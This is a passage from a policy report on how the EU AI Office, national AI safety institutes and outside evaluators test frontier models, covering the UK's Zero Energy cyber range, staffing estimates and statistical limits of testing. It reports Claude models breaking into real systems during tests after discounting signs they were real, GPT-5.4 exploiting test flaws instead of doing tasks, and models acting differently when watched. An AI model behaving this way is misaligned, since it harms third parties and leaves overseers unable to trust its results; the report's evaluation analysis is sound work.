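| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Centre in the Commerce Department | Tests models for national security risks and develops testing methods | None |
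| INESIA, France | Partnership of existing public bodies | Research on AI evaluation and security | None of its own |
| AESIA, Spain | Supervisory agency | Supervises AI systems | Market surveillance, as far as Spanish law assigns it |

France launched INESIA in early 2025 without creating a new legal entity. It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the state measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses online platforms.

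France is the only member state that belongs to the international network in its own right, alongside the EU. A Polish or Dutch authority has no national institute in the network to ask what the newest models can do, so it must turn to the AI Office or another government.

### How an institute gets to test a model

Testing usually starts with a voluntary agreement. The American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre has had similar partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024.

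The developer then gives the institute access to a model, often only days before release. The institute tests the model and reports privately to the developer, so the developer can fix faults or strengthen safeguards. Some results may appear later in the institute's publication or in the developer's report on the model.

Governments can also draw on classified knowledge that most private evaluators lack, and an assessor may need it to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its testing methods, which presumably means harmless tasks that stand in for the secret ones. An institute whose staff have security clearance can check whether the substitute resembles the real task.

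An institute cannot force a developer to give it access, and it cannot block a release or issue a certificate. If the British institute found a serious danger the day before a launch, it could warn the developer and British ministers, but only the Commission could order the developer to keep the model off the EU market.

Institutes need no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI reported results for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks with five attempts at each. It performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Such tests come too late to stop a release, and nobody can recall downloaded copies, but they show regulators roughly how long an ability takes to spread from a few companies' closed models to models anyone can download.

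### The British test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the British institute published its hardest cybersecurity evaluation so far, which tested three OpenAI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without human help. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

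AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy because it wanted to see whether a model could find its own way into a network that security experts had reviewed. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) stresses in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

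| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headlines refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get twelve in a row about one time in 20.

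Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The results surprised the institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, one with a planted route, only in April. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027.

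Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details the limits of the test, which AISI openly acknowledged. Because the safeguards were off, the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. No security staff were watching the network, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access once someone responded. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

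AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder who had already gained a first foothold would be. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Other limits can instead make the results understate what a model can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a test shows what a model managed on one occasion, not the most it could do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed but might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

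### Did the test confirm OpenAI's own rating?

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities itself, and "Critical" is the top level. A model meets OpenAI's definition of this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

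Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. In its 17 November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI stated that this model had reached that level. AISI found that its own results support the Critical rating for both models, particularly under the second part of the definition of Critical.

The evidence supports most of that description well. The models received only a general goal, and AISI judged their research to be original. The phrase "from start to finish" is harder to justify, because the set-up error gave the models part of the first step. Whether the target was hardened also depends partly on how "hardened" is defined, since a company with something valuable to protect would normally have people watching its network. AISI's conclusion is reasonable, but the next version of the range will test it better.

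This kind of confirmation is useful because AISI sells nothing to OpenAI, and because no model had attempted the range before, so OpenAI could not have trained its models on it. But AISI was agreeing with a high rating that OpenAI had already given itself. We would learn more from a case in which AISI thought a developer's rating was too low and the developer still wanted to release the model.

The timing also left little room for such a dispute. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, four days before OpenAI published its rating, whereas the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most external evaluations. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. It is unclear whether AISI's findings prompted any of these measures. The public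 learned of AISI's results two weeks after the launch.

The results were also useful outside the dispute over ratings. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations that their risks had changed. A private evaluator can publish the same findings, but it has no national security agency to pass them on to organisations such as hospitals and water companies.

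### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). According to AISI (2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the network took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

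The AI Office represents the EU in the network. Its position there is unusual because it can fine the developers whose models the other members test with the developers' agreement.

The members' three joint tests dealt mainly with testing methods. In November 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran them could change the results. This matters for enforcement because a developer facing a fine will dispute the result if two laboratories get different scores for the same model.

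The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the EU took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The participants tested two openly available models in ten languages, including French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering five areas, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round the safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

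The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The AI grader was also more reliable in some cases than in others. The participants found that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions. The EU has 24 official languages, so a developer that tests its safeguards only in English could miss faults that affect most people in the EU.

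The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). AISI describes the goal as common best practices for testing agents, and the participants were less interested in which model scored best. Agents are difficult to grade because they can appear safe when they have only failed at the task. An agent that never finds the confidential file will not leak it, and a test that looks only at the outcome would count that agent as safe, so testers have to read through the steps it took.

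AISI lists the European Commission and every other member of the network except the United States as participants in that exercise. The Australian account of the language exercise also omits the United States. However, the American centre hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members and companies looked for common ground on automated evaluation. In July 2026, the network published guidance on the same subject, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable tests.

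These exercises probably help the AI Office most by training its staff and giving it methods that other governments accept. The Office learns little from them about the risks of current models, because the models in the first two exercises are about two years old or more. None of the three exercises assessed whether a developer had complied with the law.

### How a finding could reach the AI Office

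Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model and concludes that it is much better at hacking than its developer admits. If the institute publishes the finding, the AI Office can use it like any other public evidence, and the scientific panel can cite it in an alert. Cases where the finding stays private are more difficult.

The easiest way for the AI Office to get a private finding is to ask the developer for it. The Office's power to request information would normally cover a test report that the developer holds. A promise of secrecy to the British government would probably not excuse the developer from answering, although classified passages could create a conflict between EU and British law. But the Office must know or guess that the report exists before it can ask for it.

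The Code could help with that, because signatories must include in their model reports any available reports from the independent evaluators they used to meet its testing requirement. An institute that met the Code's conditions could probably be one of these evaluators. But a developer that has hired METR or another private evaluator can treat the institute's test as an extra that the rule doesn't cover. The rule is also subject to existing confidentiality obligations, and evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

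Direct exchange between the institute and the AI Office is harder. The institute's agreement with the developer probably restricts what the institute may share. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It allows the Commission to share such information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under a confidentiality arrangement, but the British and American institutes are research and testing bodies, not regulators. On a literal reading, the AI Office could not send AISI a developer's confidential test results for comment, at least without the developer's consent.

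Developers' consent would solve most of this. The AI Office could ask signatories to agree in advance that an institute may send it any finding of serious risk and discuss the finding with it. A developer would have few good reasons to refuse, since the AI Office must keep the information confidential and could demand much of it anyway. The British government might be more reluctant, because developers could give its institute less access if they expected the results to reach a regulator that can fine them.

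The Commission can also appoint institute staff as experts for a model evaluation. A researcher from an institute could sit on the scientific panel, though the panel has few seats for British or American nationals. An institute's access agreement with OpenAI is arguably one of the contracts that the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence, even if the agreement involves no payment, so another developer could object that the expert has ties to a competitor. French experts from INESIA would raise fewer questions about sharing secrets outside the EU.

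### Free of client fees, but not of politics

Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they lack the financial incentive that notified bodies have to please clients. They can spend five months building a test no customer has ordered, and they can test several companies' models in the same way. AISI plans to run the Zero Energy test on other developers' models too, which would allow the first direct comparison.

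AI safety institutes, like private evaluators, depend on developers for access. They are in a somewhat stronger position than small private evaluators because few companies want to offend a government that might regulate them or buy from them. This advantage is weakest when the government wants to please the company, for instance to attract a new data centre.

Governments also change what their institutes work on. In February 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A body with that task may be excellent at testing AI systems, but the AI Office cannot assume that it supports the AI Act.

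Later events support this. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, wrote that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network.

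In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later, it had not published the framework, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, European officials cannot interpret American test results.

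In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre has apparently changed its name again, since the article calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Informal reporting makes it easier for political staff to learn of an awkward finding before publication and ask for a delay, though it does not prove that anyone altered a result.

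The British case is milder. After its change of name, AISI still published results that embarrassed a government hoping to stay ahead of the technology, and the change has probably made the institute stronger in cybersecurity. The drawback for the EU is that the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among systemic risks, and an institute that has turned away from bias will produce little evidence on some of those threats. The AI Office will have to commission that work itself.

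Selectively withholding results would be harder to notice than publishing a false one. If an institute publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no danger, the developer refused access, or ministers preferred not to ask for it. Institutes could remove much of this doubt by publishing, every few months, which models they had asked to test, which they had received and for how many days. This list would reveal no trade secrets, and the AI Office could use it to decide where to use its own power to demand access.

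## What staff, money and equipment do public evaluators need?

The AI Office can demand access to a model, but it also needs skilled people and a safe place to test it. In mid-2026, about 40 of its staff worked on the risks of the most advanced models. That is probably enough to repeat some of the developers' tests each year, but too few to test every new model thoroughly.

### How many people work on the most advanced models?

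Published staff figures range from 36 to more than 140 because they count different groups. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (28 July 2026) gives the lowest figure, for what it calls the evaluation unit. This is probably the AI safety unit, which the New York Times put at about 40 people in September, according to Uuk. The difference between 36 and 40 may only reflect vacancies.

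By early June, Commissioner Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A separate unit handles regulation and compliance. The two units together had 71 people just before enforcement began in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

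The Commission expects about 40 more posts in these two units during 2027. At the end of July, Fortune reported 38 additional people, presumably for the same posts.

Many of the AI Office's new staff will do work other than testing models. In late 2025, the Office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new AI under a regulator's supervision (MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). The 2026 amendment has since widened the Office's enforcement role and allowed it to set up the sandbox.

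The amendment also lets the Commission staff who supervise online platforms ask the AI Office for its opinion on AI built into those platforms. ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine, so both teams have reason to examine it. But under recital 32, they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so each team may have to ask OpenAI for the same document.

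In recital 29, the European Union calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and equipment, including "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise. The recital sets no number and does not affect the EU's budget procedure. According to Politis, the jobs the Commission advertised in July were contract positions. Contract staff at the Commission can usually stay for at most six years.

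The European Commission says the AI Office has the structures and skills it needs to use its enforcement powers. That may well be true for information requests, which need lawyers and a few specialists, but a long series of model tests needs many more people.

### The British and American institutes

| | AI Office | AI Security Institute, UK | CAISI, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, including more than 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | More than 150 (late 2024) | – |
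| Funding | €46.5 million (reported in autumn 2025) | £100 million at the start (2023) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) |
| Pay and hiring | Low pay and slow hiring (autumn 2025) | Recruited early from leading AI companies (2023) | Recruited a prominent researcher as head of AI safety (2024) |
| Risks it can test itself | Strongest in cybersecurity (June 2026) | Cybersecurity, with its own test ranges (December 2026) | National security risks (May 2026) |

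The British staff figure comes from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. He wrote that Britain alone had five times the EU's capacity, because only about 30 people at the AI Office were then working on the AI Act. He was campaigning for more staff, and he compared the whole British institute with only part of the AI Office. The AI Office's safety unit has since grown, but the British institute was still much larger at the last count.

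The funding figures are not annual budgets. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* takes the European and British sums from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In dollars, the British institute started with about two and a half times as much as the AI Office. The gap in testing capacity is probably larger, since the AI Office must also enforce rules and promote European AI.

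Pay makes the staffing difference between the AI Office and the British institute harder to close. Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two members of the AI Office had moved to the institute in 2025. Matching industry pay would be expensive per person, but an unfilled post leaves the Office unable to test for a risk if nobody else in the unit can do it.

The AI Office was also slow to fill senior posts. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations complained that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. By July 2026, Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, was the lead scientific adviser. An experienced adviser can help staff decide which of a developer's results to distrust, which matters more when staff can reproduce only some of those results.

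### Is 160 the right number?

In an open letter, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The number probably comes from the campaign group Pour Demain, whose report, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone. Voss had asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

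A rough estimate of the work shows whether 160 is plausible. Suppose developers release 20 models with systemic risk a year, and the AI Office tests each for the five groups of risks the Commission uses when it buys outside expertise. If three people spend the Code of Practice's 20 business days on each group, that is 12 evaluator-weeks per group for each model, or 1,200 a year.

Besides running tests, evaluators have to design them, read developers' reports and explain their findings to lawyers. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year and spends half that time running tests, the AI Office needs about 55 evaluators.

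| Assumption | Models a year | Risk areas | Evaluator-weeks per area | Total evaluator-weeks | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light testing | 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 | 7 |
| Moderate testing | 20 | 5 | 12 | 1,200 | 55 |
| Thorough testing | 40 | 5 | 28 | 5,600 | 255 |

In the light case, one person works for four weeks on each of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The thorough case is based on METR's assessment at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks. That assessment dealt with one question at one company, so it is a reasonable guide to what a deep investigation takes.

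If 25 people in the safety unit can run tests, they supply 550 evaluator-weeks a year. In the moderate case, that is enough to test about nine models, fewer than half of the year's total. A staff of 160 would cover the moderate case with room for lawyers, investigators and technicians, but would fall well short of the thorough one. The letter's number is therefore plausible, but halving or doubling the time per test would change that conclusion.

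The AI Office doesn't have to repeat every test, because the Act requires developers to test their own models. If it re-tested one in four of the 100 combinations of model and risk in the moderate case, it would need 300 evaluator-weeks. The present staff of 25 evaluators could do that in a year with few incidents. But if ten of them spent the year investigating incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, the other 15 would supply only 330 evaluator-weeks, leaving 30 for unexpected work.

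For this reason, AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints. Selective checks can still deter a careless developer that cannot predict which of its results the Office will check. But complaints are a poor way to choose which results to check, because outsiders rarely know enough about an unreleased test to complain about it.

### What the AI Office buys in

In 2025, the Commission announced a tender worth €9.08 million for outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists its six lots:

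- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI;
- software and infrastructure for testing AI agents on many different benchmarks.

For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops on how the harm could occur, build evaluation tools and monitor new dangers. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing the risk. The template could save evaluators a lot of time if developers use it too, because reports that describe tests in the same way are much easier to compare.

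Assuming an expert costs €150,000 a year, the whole tender would pay for about 60 years of work, or 20 people for three years. That is half as many people as in the safety unit. The real number would be lower because some of the money goes on software and infrastructure.

Hiring contractors makes sense for rare skills. The AI Office may need a virologist for only six weeks a year, which is too little work for a permanent post. But contractors take much of what they have learned with them when they leave. The money for them comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. This EU programme funds digital projects, so it cannot replace a permanent staff budget.

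The tender also doesn't create new experts in the short term. Christoph notes that fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models than there are staff in the small unit that supervises those models. Developers, governments and the Commission are all trying to hire these evaluators.

The scientific panel can help a little. Its 60 members include people with experience in engineering and technical auditing, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). If each member spent ten days a year on testing, they would supply 120 evaluator-weeks, enough to test two models in the moderate case. Ten days may be optimistic, since most members have other jobs.

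### Computing power and safe test environments

Running a test can be cheap compared with preparing it. At the median cost per run, the British institute's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range would have cost about $2,000 in total, while building the range took five months. A public evaluator with a modest computing budget can therefore do useful work on models it reaches through a provider's interface.

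Tests that retrain a model need access to its parameters and far more computing power. The AI Office could run them on the provider's machines, which avoids moving the very valuable parameters to Brussels. It would then need engineers who can check that the provider's set-up works as it should.

The test environment has become a bigger problem than the cost of computing. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, Fortune reported. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

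The mistake would have done little damage if the models had stopped when they saw signs that the systems were real. Instead, they discounted the evidence and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide it. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on a model to recognise the limits of a test and stay within them, and telling the model that nothing is real may make matters worse.

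Public evaluators run the same risk because they often test models with the safeguards switched off. The British institute made a set-up mistake that gave OpenAI's models more access than it intended, although only to a simulated company. If a government laboratory made a similar mistake with its connection to the outside world, a model could enter a real network, such as a hospital's.

Using a provider's interface doesn't remove this danger. The model runs on the provider's servers, but the commands it writes usually run on the tester's computers. The tester must make sure those computers can connect only to the provider. If the model needs software or documents from the internet, the tester can copy them into the closed network beforehand. This takes time, and if the tester leaves out something a real attacker could easily download, the model may look less dangerous than it is.

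Someone also has to watch the test. GPT-6 Astra took a median of almost 43 hours to get through the British range, so a run like that needs supervision through at least one night. Staffing a single desk around the clock takes about five people, equal to an eighth of the AI Office's safety unit. An automatic cut-off is cheaper, but engineers have to decide what should trigger it and check regularly that it works.

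Leaving the secure environment to the developer and testing on its premises would be a poor choice when the AI Office is investigating that developer's failure to contain a model. It would also leave the Office without first-hand experience of building such an environment, which it needs to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough.

### One European laboratory or many national ones?

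Article 84 of the Act requires the Commission to designate one or more Union AI testing support structures. These are laboratories that test AI at the request of market surveillance authorities or the Commission, develop new testing methods and give independent technical advice. It is unclear whether the Commission had designated any by early December 2026.

National authorities will need staff, money and equipment most once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Suppose the Portuguese authority suspects that a CV-screening tool rejects older applicants. It has the right to the developer's data, but it may have nobody who can reproduce the results. If it had access to a European laboratory, it could send the software and data there and concentrate on what the findings mean under Portuguese law.

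Demand for technical testing could be high. By May 2025, Portugal had named 14 bodies to protect fundamental rights under the Act and Bulgaria had named nine, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. All of them can request tests if a company's documents are not enough to decide a case, and few are likely to have their own laboratory.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the Parliament who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies.

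Building a separate capacity to test advanced models in each country would be wasteful. A team of six could cover perhaps two kinds of risk. One such team in each of the 27 member states would take 162 people, about as many as the open letter calls for across the whole EU, and most of them would be building similar tests. A cyber range takes months to build but only days to use on a new model, so it makes sense for countries to share one.

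A single European laboratory would also make it harder for a government to protect a company it has invested in. Zenner said that even countries with enough money might hesitate to enforce the Act against such companies. But a laboratory inside the Commission would be exposed to the Commission's own trade and industrial interests. If it made a mistake, there might be nobody else in Europe with the equipment to find it.

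National teams have other advantages. An Estonian evaluator will notice when a recruitment tool misunderstands an Estonian CV, and a Spanish inspector can visit a company that uses such a tool. Security agencies may also give their own government secret information that they would not send to Brussels. France's INESIA, which includes the national cybersecurity agency, would be a natural partner for tests that need such information.

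The best arrangement is probably a European laboratory that tests the most advanced models and runs the most expensive test environments, alongside small national teams that know local languages and industries. The international network found that small differences in method can change the results, so at least one national institute should be able to repeat the laboratory's most important tests.

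The EU will have to decide soon whether to pay for a shared laboratory, because any expansion by 2030 falls under its next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, which the Commission proposed in July 2025. Recital 29 does not settle that budget, so supporters need to secure the money in the negotiations. A laboratory designated in 2028 would come after the first high-risk rules have started to apply. The Commission could avoid this delay by first designating an existing laboratory, such as a national institute or a university centre, and expanding it later.

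## How much can present tests show?

Even a fully staffed laboratory is limited by what its tests can measure. With enough trials, assessors can show that the stadium's face-recognition system has an error rate below a stated limit, provided the test conditions resemble those at the stadium. They cannot rule out a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model in the same way, because a model that fails one test may succeed in another with better tools or more time.

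### Counting mistakes in a defined use

Suppose the stadium system's developer promises that the software wrongly flags no more than one visitor in 10,000. The assessors let n people who are not banned walk through the gate, and the system flags none of them. If the true false-alarm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were higher, a test with no false alarms would occur less than 5% of the time.

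Engineers use the same reasoning, called zero-failure testing, to certify mechanical and electrical parts (*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, 2024). The number of trials needed grows in proportion to how rare the error must be.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | The same for each of ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 290 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
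| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 299,560 |

A test with 29 volunteers playing banned fans can therefore show that the system misses fewer than one banned fan in ten, provided it recognises all 29. Confirming the promise about false alarms takes about 30,000 people.

A clean result for the whole crowd also proves little about a small group within it. If women over 60 make up 2% of the 30,000, the test included 600 of them, and the upper bound for that group is as high as one in 200. To support the promise for every group, the assessors need about 30,000 people from each. With ten groups, if they want 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, they can test each group at 99.5% confidence, which takes about 53,000 people per group. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives this correction as one option.

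A test that allows no errors will often fail a good system. A system with a true false-alarm rate of one in 20,000, half the promised rate, would complete 30,000 trials without a false alarm only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some errors. To allow one false alarm, the assessors need about 47,400 people. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example in which a car's software must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs. If assessors use 100,000 test images and require 99.99% confidence, the software passes if it misses fewer than 149.

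All these figures assume independent trials, which are harder to get than images. If the system's mistakes depend mainly on a person's face, 100 photographs each of 300 people are closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and 300 trials without an error support an upper limit on the error rate of only one in 100. Filming a full stadium would supply 40,000 people in an afternoon, but the next match would add far fewer new ones because many of the same fans come back.

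### When the stadium differs from the test

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. The stop-sign calculation in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) depends on a representative sample of images from public streets in Germany, so it does not cover streets in Portugal.

Suppose the stadium system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000 in dry weather but one in 100 in heavy rain, and one visit in 20 takes place in heavy rain. The overall rate is then about six in 10,000, six times the promised limit. Testing another 300,000 people in dry weather would measure the dry-weather rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher overall rate.

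A change in how the customer uses the system can raise the error rate more than the weather does. Suppose the assessors tested the system with photographs of 20 banned fans, and the club later joins a national list of 2,000. The software now compares every visitor with 100 times as many faces, so the rate of false alarms could rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. At a match with 40,000 visitors, the system would wrongly flag about 400 people instead of four, although the software is the same and the certificate is still valid. A certificate that includes an error rate should therefore also state the length of the list, the camera positions and the lighting.

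### Why failing to find an ability proves little

Assessors can describe a stadium, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do, so there is no obvious population of requests to sample from. Attackers also don't choose requests at random. They keep trying until something works, and one working method may be all they need.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean test result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The assessor wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers at a stated rate or at half that rate, and initially considers both equally likely. If the stated rate is one in 100, the clean result lowers the probability of that rate from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence against it. If the stated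 rate is one in 1,000, the probability falls only to about 44%, and at one in 100,000 it barely changes.

Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Kaur finds that even 100,000 requests cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the most dangerous kinds of answer are that rare. By contrast, a single dangerous answer that the assessor can reproduce is enough to show that the model can produce it.

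Skilled attackers provide better evidence than long lists of requests. If a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 requests to provide equally strong evidence. Kaur chose these percentages as an illustration, and an assessor would have to estimate the real ones by testing the team on models whose abilities are already known. If the team would also break safe models 90% of the time, its failure would not help the assessor tell whether a model is dangerous or safe.

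An assessor can miss an ability if the model lacks a tool it needs, runs out of time, or refuses the task because its safeguards are on. The task may also be impossible, for instance because a file is missing. Charnock and colleagues point out that limited access to the model's internals also hides some abilities. Test questions that appeared in the training data distort results in both directions. A model may score well from memory, or it may have learned to refuse the requests in a public benchmark but still answer them when they are reworded. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.

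### How much does the set-up change the result?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, the British institute, measured how time and computing power affect test results. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. Each model attempted every task ten times and was told in only five of those attempts whether its answers were correct. The researchers also included earlier results from two sets of hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

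Higher limits raised scores considerably in most areas, and newer models usually gained more than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives figures from this work, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites another figure, from the institute's tests on simulated company networks.

| What the testers measured | Token limit | Effect of the higher limit |
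|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 1 million → 10 million | Scores about 25% higher |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million → up to 5 million | Scores about 22% higher |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 10 million → 100 million | Performance up to 59% higher, and still rising |
| Longest hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 2.5 million → 50 million | From about 2 hours to about 14 |

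The last row matters most for regulation. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can do a full working day's hacking. The same model would fall below that threshold at the lower token limit and well above it at the higher one, so whoever sets the limit could decide whether the safeguards apply.

More computing power does not improve results on every test. On the medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work. An attacker trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt succeeded, but someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. The hacking results are therefore a poor guide to how much the results of a test for biological risk would change with more computing power.

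The assessor's judgement can matter as much as the budget. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that the model had sometimes exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

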